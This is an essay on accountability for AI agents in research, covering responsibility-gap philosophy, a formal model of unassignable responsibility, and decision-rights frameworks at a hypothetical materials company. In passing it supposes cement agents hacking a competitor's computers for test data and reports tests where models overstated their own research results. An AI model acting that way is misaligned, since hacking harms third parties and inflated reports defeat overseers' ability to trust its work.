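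Johannes Himmelreich attacks the premise about control more directly in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders can control whether such weapons inflict harm. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that existing practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. In the cement case, the director, the vendor, the safety officer and the engineer who let the agents order chemicals might all bear some responsibility, so the company would face the problem of many hands rather than a responsibility gap.

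This reply moves too easily from taking a risk to deserving blame for the result. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Like the driver with epilepsy, he chose to drive, knew that driving sometimes kills and caused the injury, yet few people would blame him. The driver with epilepsy is blameworthy because driving with a substantial chance of a seizure is an unreasonable risk. If his doctor had assured him that medication controlled the seizures, most people would blame him less. Similarly, someone who chooses to deploy a machine deserves blame for the harm it causes only if they should not have taken the risk. The handbook chapter adds that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

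Somebody then has to decide which risks are reasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, tolerating as little failure as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that courts have settled standards of care for bridges but are still arguing about them for AI. They also fear that engineers would set the standard themselves and then honestly conclude that they had met it. The director faces both situations in one project, because her laboratory has long-established rules for ventilation but may have none for how freely an agent may substitute one chemical for another.

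### Whether a gap would do any harm

In a 2022 article on AI, Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps would be much of a problem even if they existed. The handbook chapter supports this view with examples of what people want from blame. If they want to prevent another accident, a programmer may be able to correct the system without anyone being punished. If they want to affirm the worth of a victim, they can do so in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. But a company that expects no blame has less reason to correct its system, and a funeral does not tell the family why the person died.

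Kevin Jon Heller argues that the law already treats a soldier's honest mistake as an accident for which nobody is criminally responsible, so autonomous weapons should worry people only if they widen this accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that the gaps in human and autonomous warfare are hard to compare. Similarly, a company that cannot say which of its committee members approved a failed project can either fix that problem or treat it as the standard its AI system has to match.

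John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, every option sacrifices something important. People who must make these choices and answer for them can suffer badly, and Danaher thinks that handing some of the choices to machines may be a good way to spare them. The argument is plausible for a doctor who has two minutes to decide. It is weaker for the research director, who has three months to compare technicians' exposure with the price of a battery. Sparing her the burden would leave the technicians with nobody to ask about the choice itself, though whoever handed it to the machine could be asked to defend that decision.

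People also remain responsible when they keep machines out of a decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) considers a commander who prefers a familiar human process to a tightly constrained AI system that would probably kill fewer civilians. She accepts avoidable deaths for her own "moral safety". Likewise, a director who refused to look at the system's proposals could be responsible for missing a safer solvent among them.

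### Accepting responsibility in advance

An organisation that names someone before the work begins may also be relying on the idea that a person can become responsible by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens defend a strong version, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A president or general would agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame or praise for whatever autonomous weapons do in a war. The agreement might be her only link to a particular attack. She must agree freely, knowing that the weapons make their own decisions. If no one is willing to agree, nobody should deploy the weapons. They compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' actions as part of the job, even when no clear chain of causes leads back to her.

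The arrangement gives the commander a strong reason to test the weapons, and everyone knows whom to confront after an atrocity. But an army could get both advantages by conscripting an unwilling officer to take the blame, which Champagne and Tonkens would regard as scapegoating. They rely on the commander's consent to make the blame fair.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by consenting to be blamed. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is mainly a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in a relationship, but on each account it responds to a fault. A person is at fault if she does something harmful or wrong without justification or excuse. Suppose a commander signs an agreement to take the blame for what a machine does. If she took a justified risk and was careful, she is not at fault,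 so signing does not make her blameworthy. If she was careless, she would be to blame even if she had not signed. Kiener compares her to someone who declares himself worthy of hate, which does not make it fitting to hate him.

Champagne and Tonkens appeal to medical consent, through which a patient takes on some responsibility for the risks of a treatment. As Kiener explains it, the patient gives up the right to complain if a known risk materialises, as long as the doctor met professional standards. Consent settles who bears the loss without making the patient to blame for the injury. By analogy, the director could agree to bear certain burdens if the cement project goes wrong, such as facing the technician or giving up a bonus, but the analogy does not show that she would deserve them as punishment.

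Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof that they were blameworthy. Kiener asks whether a commander could volunteer for this strict liability and finds the idea unsuitable. Strict liability mostly concerns minor offences with little stigma, and it usually puts the burden on those who gain most from a dangerous activity. War crimes carry a severe stigma, and a commander is not the main beneficiary of her country's weapons. She would also choose only once, on taking the post, without knowing what she might have to answer for. The arrangement would be fairer if the army let her refuse later, but each refusal would again leave nobody responsible.

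These objections have less force in the laboratory. A failed cement carries little stigma, and the director makes a new decision each quarter about three particular projects. Her refusal need not leave a gap in responsibility. If the company funds a project only when someone has agreed to answer for it, a project that nobody accepts never starts, so it cannot injure anyone. Champagne and Tonkens already propose this rule for weapons, but it does not answer Kiener's point about fault.

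Champagne and Tonkens (2023) answered that point in a later paper, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*. They ask the reader to imagine a robot that kills innocent people and a mob that blames a bystander. In a second version, the person blamed had switched the robot on after publicly promising to answer for it, and the blame seems far more justified. They admit that this departs from the usual view of blame, but contend that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", because the robot would have done nothing if she had not vouched for it.

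The comparison shows that blaming her is fairer than blaming the bystander, but not that she deserves blame. Williams's lorry driver would not have hit the child if he had stayed at home, but that doesn't make him guilty. In the second story, the person releases a machine that frightens people and whose behaviour she knows she cannot foresee. That sounds reckless, and her recklessness, rather than any promise, could explain the reader's reaction.

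Suppose two directors at different companies make the same careful checks and fund the same cement, but only one has agreed in writing to answer for the project. In both laboratories, the AI agents switch additives and the resulting gas injures a technician. The director who signed has behaved no worse than the other, but because of her agreement she owes her technician an explanation and help. The other director may be free to say that the matter is not hers.

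Now suppose that neither director read the toxicology report. The first had agreed to check the project's risks. The second might honestly say that reading such reports was the safety officer's job. Here the agreement does affect blame, because it created a duty that the first director neglected. Kiener is therefore too quick to call the agreement redundant whenever there is fault, since it may be part of what makes an omission a fault. The first director deserves blame for what she failed to do, but signing the agreement does not make her guilty of everything the agents did.

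### Taking on the duty to answer

Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable by an act of will, but cannot make themselves blameworthy that way. An answerable person has a moral obligation to explain the incident to those who have a right to ask. She may also have to apologise, check on the injured and take precautions against it happening again. She can accept these obligations before or after the harm.

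Kiener defends this by analogy with promises. According to the philosopher David Owens, promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them, and promising lets one person give another that control. Kiener thinks that injured people have a similar interest. The technician wants someone to owe him an explanation of the accident, which is more than having a helpful colleague who happens to explain it. He also wants to decide whether to release that person from the obligation. If nobody owes him an explanation, the company is treating his injury like damage to equipment.

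According to Kiener, only people who took part in developing or using the AI system can take on this duty. If someone from the accounts department offered to answer for the gas leak, they would probably insult the technician and might distract attention from people with more to explain. Kiener adds that taking on the duty is most valuable when done by people who were close to the outcome or contributed a lot to it. The research director qualifies because she chose the project that the agents were working on.

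Taking responsibility after an accident is voluntary, so it is possible that nobody will. Kiener objects that if Champagne and Tonkens gave commanders more discretion, they would leave it to chance whether anyone accepts liability. The same is true of his own proposal if everyone waits until after the accident. A company can avoid this by making answerability a term of the director's job. Answerability is a duty to explain and put things right, so requiring her to accept it in advance is fairer than requiring her to accept blame. The technician may still want to see someone punished, and Kiener does not claim that answerability can satisfy that wish.

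Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) reaches a similar result without requiring anyone's agreement. He argues that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build, somewhat as parents are with what their children do. Parents may feel bound to apologise and pay for a window their child broke, even if they supervised the child well. This could explain why an engineer should not walk away from a harmful system merely because she never signed anything. An explicit agreement settles which of many people should speak to the technician. Entanglement is less useful for this, since the vendor's programmers, the company's engineers and the director might all be entangled with the cement agents.

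### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the responsibility gap a mathematical form. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which both people and AI agents can hold, and require any legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Anyone with a share in a type of outcome must have had some causal effect on it.
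- **Foreseeability Bound.** Nobody's share can exceed the probability of that type of outcome given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one share must reach a minimum size fixed in advance.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

They prove, within their model, that no division can satisfy all four once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and work in a feedback loop with people, each responding to the other. The model measures two kinds of autonomy from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the extent to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, so that she cannot infer them from her own. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy. The theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among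 the AI agents in loops with people, written Λ.

Everyone in the loop has to predict at least one AI agent whose behaviour is partly independent and partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that nobody in it can foresee an outcome that emerges from the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. The Foreseeability Bound then limits each share to 1 − Λ. Let C_min be the smallest loop that contains both people and AI agents, and |C_min| the number of participants in it, counting both. Attributability excludes everyone outside that loop from sharing in the outcomes that emerge from it. All the shares together can therefore come to no more than

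|C_min| × (1 − Λ).

Completeness requires them to add up to 1. That is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. This threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Their first numerical case is a clinic. A diagnostic model passes its findings to a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model. The diagnostic model has executive autonomy of 0.30 and epistemic autonomy of 0.85, which multiply to 0.255. The recommender has 0.25 and 0.70, which multiply to 0.175, so Λ is 0.175. The second case has ten traders and compliance officers working with eight trading agents, and its smallest mixed loop also has three participants. Tibebu and Shemtaga then make the trading agents more autonomous:

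| Case | Λ | Threshold | Largest possible total of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.175 | 0.667 | 3 × 0.825 = 2.475 |
| Trading | 0.621 | 0.667 | 3 × 0.379 = 1.137 |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.667 | 3 × 0.300 = 0.900 |

In the last row, a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and oversight boards do not solve this, because they do not change what anyone could have foreseen. Better explanations help only if they make the agents less autonomous, as the model defines autonomy. The theorem does not apply if officials review what AI systems produce and the systems do not react to the officials within the same round of decisions, because there is then no mixed loop.

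The autonomy figures are illustrative. Tibebu and Shemtaga's calculations on 3,000 randomly generated groups of people and agents confirmed that the model behaves as they derived, and they say that measuring real systems is the next step. The clinic's total of 2.475 is less reassuring than it looks because it includes shares for two pieces of software. The physician is the only person in the loop, and she can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility. At least 17.5% must therefore go to the diagnostic model and the recommender, neither of which can be held accountable.

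### Why a limit based on foresight is too strict

The proof uses Attributability, the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness, but not Non-Vacuity. It depends mostly on the Foreseeability Bound, which turns a probability into a ceiling on responsibility. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, who dies. The death had a probability of one in six when he pulled the trigger, so his share of the responsibility can be at most one sixth. Attributability forbids assigning the rest to people who had no effect on the death, but Completeness requires that someone bear it. The three axioms therefore conflict in a case with no AI and no loop, although Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that arrangements without mixed loops can always satisfy them.

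Almost everyone would call the man fully responsible. Foresight matters because it made him aware that he was risking a life, and the one-in-six odds do not reduce his blame to one sixth. Similarly, the driver with epilepsy may have thought a seizure unlikely on any given trip, but he knew enough to see that he should not drive.

Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that an organisation can escape the impossibility by giving up some of the axioms. Their example is a single human overseer who takes a share of responsibility large enough to satisfy Non-Vacuity, with the rest distributed so that the total is complete. If the overseer had no causal effect on the outcome, this violates both Attributability and the Foreseeability Bound. The research director did affect what came out of the cement agents' loop, because the agents would never have run if she had funded something else. Making her answer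 for it therefore drops only the Foreseeability Bound.

Role-based and strict responsibility deliberately drop that bound. A captain answers for officers whose misconduct she could not predict, and in some cases a manufacturer must pay for injuries it could not have foreseen. These rules exist so that somebody investigates, compensates the injured and makes changes, which is necessary even when nobody could have foreseen the accident. The theorem therefore doesn't count against such rules, but it does count against an organisation that makes one person answer for everything its highly autonomous agents do while assuring her that she will never answer for more than she could foresee.

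### What the director can foresee

How much a person can foresee depends on how narrowly one describes the outcome. The director could have predicted that a project on new cement mixtures might expose someone to a harmful substance, though not that the agents would choose this additive or that this technician would be at the bench.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also group outcomes into types, but their limit on foresight is too low for common ones. Suppose one in five of the laboratory's past chemical projects exposed someone to a harmful substance. The director can then estimate the chance that a new project will do so at about 20%, even if she knows nothing about what the agents will do. If the agents' compound autonomy were 0.9, the theorem would limit her foresight to 10%. A more detailed formula in the paper's appendix sets the limit at the outcome's ordinary frequency plus an amount for what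 she knows about the agents' actions. That formula allows the 20% estimate, and the theorem's simpler limit does not follow from it when an outcome is common.

She meets the traditional conditions for responsibility for the choice of direction, because she knew the aim and the main kinds of risk and could have chosen differently. If the toxicology report warned of dangerous gases and she funded the project without asking about ventilation, she is to blame for not asking, and the agents' choice of additive does not excuse her. If she asked the right questions and the agents had reasonable limits, she is not to blame for the substitution. She still owes the technician an explanation and a safer laboratory, because she agreed to answer for the project.

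Some harms are ones nobody would expect from the project. Suppose the cement agents, short of test data, break into a competitor's computers and copy its results. The first director to face this might reasonably say that she had prepared for burns and fumes but had no reason to expect hacking. She could accept a duty to answer for it, but she would have done nothing wrong to be blamed for, and here Matthias would be right that there is a gap. Once the incident was public, later directors could not use the same excuse. The handbook chapter observes that a driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because knowing it is part of being a driver. Similarly, keeping up with what AI agents have done in other laboratories is part of the director's job.

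## Deciding which step the name attaches to

The research director can be responsible for choosing cement, but the project involves thousands of other choices. Someone told the AI system what to look for, the system ranked what it found, an agent picked the additive, and a technician agreed to run the test. A company that follows MIT Sloan Management Review's advice to name a human for every decision still has to decide which of these choices the director is responsible for.

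### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, were trying to explain how companies survive when the people who run them do not own them. They divided an organisation's decisions into four steps, which fit the materials company like this:

| Step | What it involves | At the materials company |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The AI system writes 400 of them |
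| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to carry out | The research director picks three |
| Implementation | Carrying out the chosen proposals | Staff and AI agents run simulations, order chemicals and make samples |
| Monitoring | Measuring how well people decided, and rewarding them accordingly | The director checks the projects and the board judges the director |

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". They claim that organisations separate management from control when the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial results.

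Suppose a manager proposes a new factory. If it fails, the shareholders lose their money, while he keeps his salary and perhaps some prestige from having built it. If he could also approve the factory and measure its success, he could build it for his own benefit. Headquarters can't easily make the proposals itself, because he knows the machines and the customers, and such detailed knowledge is hard to pass on. The company therefore lets him propose and build, and has other people approve and check. For the same reason, auditors recommend that an employee who bills customers should not record the payments.

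The exception is a small firm in which a few people have all the relevant knowledge. Two chemists who own a start-up can propose, approve and carry out their own projects, because they will lose their own money if they choose badly. Fama and Jensen expect them to separate these steps once outsiders invest.

This reasoning only partly applies to an AI system, which has no desire for prestige. But the system loses nothing if the cement fails, and its ranking may depart from the company's interests for other reasons. Its training may favour proposals that resemble the published literature, or its vendor may earn more when customers run long simulations. In Epoch AI's tests, models wrote up their own research more favourably than the experiments justified. If one model wrote the proposals, approved them, ran the work and judged the results, a single error could pass through all four steps unnoticed.

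Fama and Jensen's theory supports separating the proposer from the approver, but it does not favour one approver over several. The organisations they examine have some form of board at the top, and they think a group there helps to stop one manager from both running and approving everything. The research director is an employee who would bear little of the shareholders' losses, so by their reasoning she needs a board above her.

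### Which steps machines have taken over

Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments and execute them, so machines now take part in both halves of decision management. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

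All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and they sampled only academics on one of its plans, so companies may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that AI systems influence the broad direction more than the exact question, and the materials company wants a person to choose the direction.

Governance proposals such as *Who Can Say No?* reserve ratification for a person, and official guidance often includes checkpoints where someone must approve an agent's action. However, AI systems already do part of the ratifying. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes systems that generate candidate models, evaluate them against data, identify the promising ones and propose experiments to decide among those. If nobody looks at the candidates the system passed over, the system has made part of the choice.

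### More hypotheses than anyone can test

When machines make proposals easy to produce, the later steps determine how much an organisation achieves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026) provides the best evidence so far that this is happening. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists who reported a net time saving put it at nearly seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

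Of the 637 scientists in the survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. He notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

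A longer backlog would matter less if it consisted of bad ideas that a laboratory could delete. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Gamble infers that a laboratory with limited capacity and a growing list of plausible ideas has a selection problem. That is reasonable, but the survey is more direct evidence of a bottleneck in testing than of one in choosing.

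Other writers also expect testing to be the constraint. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, and scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect it to yield something. Someone or something has to supply that reason for each idea that is tested.

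The constraint varies by field. A computer scientist can often test an idea on a computer, while a biologist may need living animals. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments that laboratories can now automate are mostly in chemistry. The materials company may therefore overcome the constraint sooner than a drug company. But even if automation let the materials company pursue 30 directions a quarter instead of three, it would still turn down 370.

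### Organisations that already name one decider

Companies had more ideas than they could fund long before AI, and several widely used management methods let one person choose which to pursue. Scrum organises software development into short cycles called sprints and assigns each product a product owner. wibas' *Product Owner* reproduces the product owner's duties from the official guide, and *Scrum Background* reproduces the developers' duties. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* explains RAPID (recommend, agree, perform, input, decide), in which the person who decides "has the D".

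Apple uses the term "directly responsible individual", or DRI, which *How Apple works* (Lashinsky, 2011) made more widely known. The design sprint, which Jake Knapp developed at Google as a five-day method for testing a product idea, has a "Decider".

| Role | What the person decides | What stays with others | What the single name is meant to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrum's product owner | The product goal and the order of the backlog, which is the list of work waiting for the team | Developers plan each sprint, maintain quality and adapt the plan daily | Competing instructions about what matters most |
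| Holder of the "D" in RAPID | Which course of action the organisation commits to | Colleagues recommend, advise, agree or veto, and carry out the decision | Unclear accountability and overlapping committees |
| Apple's DRI | How to deliver the item beside their name, which may be a small task or a whole product | Colleagues do much of the work | Confusion about who is responsible |
| Design sprint's Decider | Which problem to tackle and which sketch to turn into a prototype | The team sketches solutions, gives its opinions, and builds and tests the prototype | Long debates, and choices that an absent boss later reverses |

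The product owner is the closest match for the research director, because both rank the items on a list when there isn't time for all of them. The guide says the owner is "one person, not a committee". She may let others write and order the items, but she remains accountable for the result. By that rule, an AI system could draft and order the backlog, and the owner would still be accountable for it. She is also accountable for the goal, so her accountability begins before anyone writes the list.

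Bain & Company illustrates RAPID with Wyeth Pharmaceuticals, which needed a new plant in Ireland to make its drug Enbrel before competitors caught up. Advice had been moving slowly through overlapping committees. Wyeth identified who should recommend a course of action and who could veto it, and gave many of the decisions to Cavan Redmond, the head of its biotech division. Under RAPID, anyone who vetoes a proposal must offer an alternative or take the dispute to the person with the authority to decide. The case explains how the method works but is weak evidence that it improves decisions, because Bain sells advice on RAPID and does not compare Wyeth with a company that kept its committees.

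In RAPID, a single decider depends on the recommender, who by Bain & Company's definitions gathers the facts and proposes the alternatives. Blenko, Mankins and Rogers, three Bain consultants, warn that assigning the decider role is "less than half the story" because the decider needs good recommendations and advice. At the materials company, the AI system is the recommender, so the director's choice can be only as good as the alternatives it gives her.

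Scott Forstall's case at Apple is an example of a DRI facing consequences. He was the DRI for Siri and for Apple's maps, whose launch in 2012 went so badly that the company apologised. He lost his post soon afterwards, and Fortune (2012) reported having heard that he refused to sign the apology. However, a DRI may be delivering work that somebody else chose, so the role is a weaker precedent for naming the person who picks a direction.

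Chemjobber (2011), who blogs about careers in chemistry, quoted the magazine's description of the DRI and hoped the idea would "catch on everywhere", but also noted that Apple has far more control over its products than a pharmaceutical executive has over biology. Cement chemistry is similarly hard to control, so a board that dismissed the director whenever samples cracked would often be punishing her for results she could not control.

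### Naming someone for every output

The materials company could attach a name to everything its AI system produces, including each recipe and each order for chemicals. Software vendors' contracts already do something similar. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that providers generally let users own the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, requires Copilot users to ensure that the tool's suggestions do not break the law. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

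These contracts treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, no matter how much it did on its own. Treude thinks this makes sense for a closely supervised assistant, but less sense for agents that plan and execute many steps. Users may not know they carry this responsibility, because they usually see the terms only when they create an account.

Naming someone for each output helps because outputs are what hurt people. A chemist who reads the new cement recipe before a robot mixes it may notice that the additive will release a toxic gas. The director, who chose to pursue cement two months earlier, has no chance to notice this.

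The main drawback is the time checking takes. Suppose the agents write 300 recipes a week and a chemist needs ten minutes to check each one properly. The checks take 50 hours, more than one person's working week. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI already spend more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs. If the company names a chemist for every recipe and gives him no extra time to check them, he will sign recipes he has not read.

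Blenko and colleagues suggest reducing such sign-offs by writing guidelines for recurring decisions and requiring approval only when a decision falls outside them. The company could let agents vary the proportions of approved ingredients but have them refer any recipe with a new substance to the chemist. He would then have time to read the recipes that reach him, including the one with the new additive. This is a sensible way to control hazards, but the company would still have to decide whether to work on cement at all.

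### Naming someone for the direction

Naming the director who sets the direction makes her accountable for that choice. There are only three directions a quarter, so she can study each one, and she chooses before the company spends the money. She works less closely with the details than the chemist does, but the company can name both of them, the chemist for hazardous recipes and the director for the choice of cement.

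She doesn't have time to read the whole list. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to read a proposal, check its main claim and think about what could go wrong. Reviewing all 400 would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks in a thirteen-week quarter. She has other work, so she asks the system for a shortlist of 20, which she can review in 10 hours.

The ranking rule removes 380 of the 400 proposals before anyone looks at them, and the director rejects 17 of the remaining 20. The rule accounts for about 96% of the 397 rejections, yet the company records the whole selection under her name.

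Even if she spent a full 40-hour week on the task, she could read only 80 proposals, and the rule would still remove 80% of the list. She could skim all 400 in 20 hours, but at three minutes each she would mostly be reading the system's summaries. She therefore has real authority over relatively few of the proposals, though she has formal authority to choose any of them.

The recruiter in *The decision no one authored* has the same problem. Her firm trained its AI system on old hiring records and set it to predict who would be a "high performer". She can override any ranking, but the system has already applied a definition of merit that she never examined. The director may likewise choose carefully among 20 proposals without asking what put them at the top.

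### Naming someone for the goal and the ranking rule

The company could instead name whoever tells the system what to look for and how to rank what it finds. Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help researchers choose among hypotheses by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The hard part is deciding what to optimise for, since an easy experiment may add little and an expensive, uncertain one may be worth far more.

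Suppose the materials company uses those three measures, each scored out of ten, and considers two sets of weights. A cautious rule gives 60% of the weight to feasibility, 10% to novelty and 30% to expected value. An ambitious rule gives 20% to feasibility, 20% to novelty and 60% to expected value.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Novelty | Expected value | Score under the cautious rule | Score under the ambitious rule |
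|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement that sets in the cold | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| A slightly better tile adhesive | 9 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

If a proposal needs a score of 6.5 to reach the top 20 under either rule, the director never sees the cement under the cautious rule or the adhesive under the ambitious rule. The system's chemistry is the same in both cases, but the amount of risk the company wants to take is different, and whoever set the weights decided that amount.

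The weights could also add to a tendency scientists already report. Nearly half of those in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work, though most saw broader agendas and more ambition in their fields. A company that adopted the cautious rule without much thought could fill its shortlist with adhesives every quarter and blame the AI system for the lack of variety its own rule had caused.

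An advantage of naming someone for the rule is that the rule affects every proposal, including the 380 that no person reads, and the board can examine it before the system runs. But it would be a mistake to name someone only for the rule and then fund whatever ranked highest. That person would resemble the participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments who set a dial towards profit and left a machine to misreport the die rolls. If she had asked only for "the highest expected value", she could say that she never chose a project with a dangerous solvent.

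Many ranking rules are also less exact than a set of weights. An employee may ask a language model to rank the proposals by commercial promise, and the ranking then depends mostly on how the model interprets "promise". If the vendor updates the model, the ranking may change even though nobody at the company has changed the instruction. The person who answers for the rule must therefore also answer for the choice of model and for checking how it applies the instruction.

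The company should name the director as the person responsible for the direction, and also for the goal and the ranking rule. *The decision no one authored* supports this with a list of five points at which people tend to skip their own judgement: choosing the ends a system serves, setting the standards its outputs must meet, checking the outputs, accepting them for use, and answering for the final form. Picking three proposals from a shortlist is mainly acceptance. By then, someone has settled the ends and the standards, or the company has left them to the system's defaults.

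Fama and Jensen's theory suggests that a director who sets the rule and also picks from the shortlist is partly initiating the proposals she later approves. She could adjust the weights until her favourite project appeared in the top 20, then present it to the board as the system's recommendation. The board can prevent this by approving the goal and the rule before the system produces its list, and by requiring her to explain any later change. This would be needless work in a start-up whose two owners do everything.

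The director can have a data scientist draft the rule, just as a product owner can have others write her backlog, provided that the director understands what the rule favours and has the power to change it. A register that lists an owner for each running agent is also useful, mostly for finding out who can switch the agent off.

If a competitor later makes a fortune from a sealant that the system ranked 212th, the board can ask the director why the rule ranked it there. She may have a good answer, for example that the sealant looked too expensive to test given what anyone knew then. But she cannot excuse herself by saying it was never on her shortlist.

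## Choosing the person

The materials company wants one person to answer for the goal, the ranking rule and the three directions it funds. The research director is the obvious candidate, but the company could also name the leader of the cement team, the vendor of the AI system or the chief executive. Asking what the person must be able to do is more useful than going by job title, because two companies can give the same title to people with very different powers.

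### What the person needs

The person who answers for a project needs the power to refuse proposals and the power to stop projects. Someone with neither can't change what happens, so there is little point in holding her accountable for it. If the company lets the director choose any three proposals but makes her spend the whole budget, she has to fund a bad one in a quarter with only two good ones. If she can cancel a project only at the quarterly budget meeting and the frost tests fail in the second week, the agents go on ordering chemicals for another eleven weeks.

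Ross King built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) recommends that before institutions deploy an AI scientist, they specify who may authorise each class of experiment and who can suspend the system.

The person must also know enough to disagree with the system for good reasons. King says scientists need not understand every detail of an AI system, just as they need not understand every transistor in an instrument, but they must be able to judge whether it suits the purpose. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger et al., 2025), a workshop report by German physicists and computing specialists, sets a stricter standard for industry by calling for a designated individual, such as a product owner, who can verify the algorithms.

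Competence matters because a person with poor judgment can make the choice worse. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were particularly common in decision-making tasks, and collaboration helped more when the person alone was better than the AI. The company could test its candidates by giving them proposals from five years ago, whose results it now knows, and comparing their choices with the system's. The test would overstate the system's ability if its training data included those results.

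Even a competent director must be able to see the whole option set, the agents' logs and any faults the supplier knows about. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations can find agents from outside suppliers difficult to observe and control. It recommends asking suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and to log the tools those agents use. If a supplier can't do this, the organisation should consider another product or give the agents less to do. The company should settle these terms before it names the director, because she will have little bargaining power after an accident.

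She also needs time, and supervising current projects may take more of it than choosing new ones. Suppose each project lasts a year and needs two hours of her attention a week. If she starts three projects a quarter, she will have twelve by the end of the first year, which take 24 hours a week. If project leaders do most of the supervision and she spends 20 minutes a week on each project's report, the total falls to four hours. A company that counts only the hours she spends on the shortlist may choose someone who is too busy to stop the projects she starts.

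Seniority matters as well as formal power. A junior analyst might have written authority to cancel the cement project but not dare to use it after the chief executive has announced the product to investors. But people at the top have less time and usually know less about cement. A workable rule is to name the most junior person who can refuse or stop the project without asking permission, and would dare to. Someone more junior would have to answer for the project without real authority over it, like the loan workers who had to explain refusals they could not reverse.

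Finally, the director may leave her job before the cement is developed. If she does, she should still answer for having chosen it, but she can't answer for continuing it. Her successor could have a month to review each running project and then accept, change or stop it. Someone must also have authority in the meantime. IMDA recommends denying agents' actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. A laboratory needs an exception to that rule, because a technician may have to cool a reactor before it is safe to leave.

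### One name or several

Sometimes a company has to name two people. Suppose the materials company develops the cement jointly with a builder, and each firm's research director can veto the project. Since either director could have stopped it, each should answer for the whole choice rather than half of it. The firms also need a rule for disagreements, such as funding a project only if both directors accept it.

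Di Bella and colleagues describe a different arrangement for research teams, in which members share accountability for the outcome and each is responsible for their own contribution. This works when a forum can separate the contributions. If one physicist calibrated a detector and another wrote the analysis, an investigator can ask each about their own part. A selection is harder to divide, because the reason for funding the cement includes the reasons for turning down everything else.

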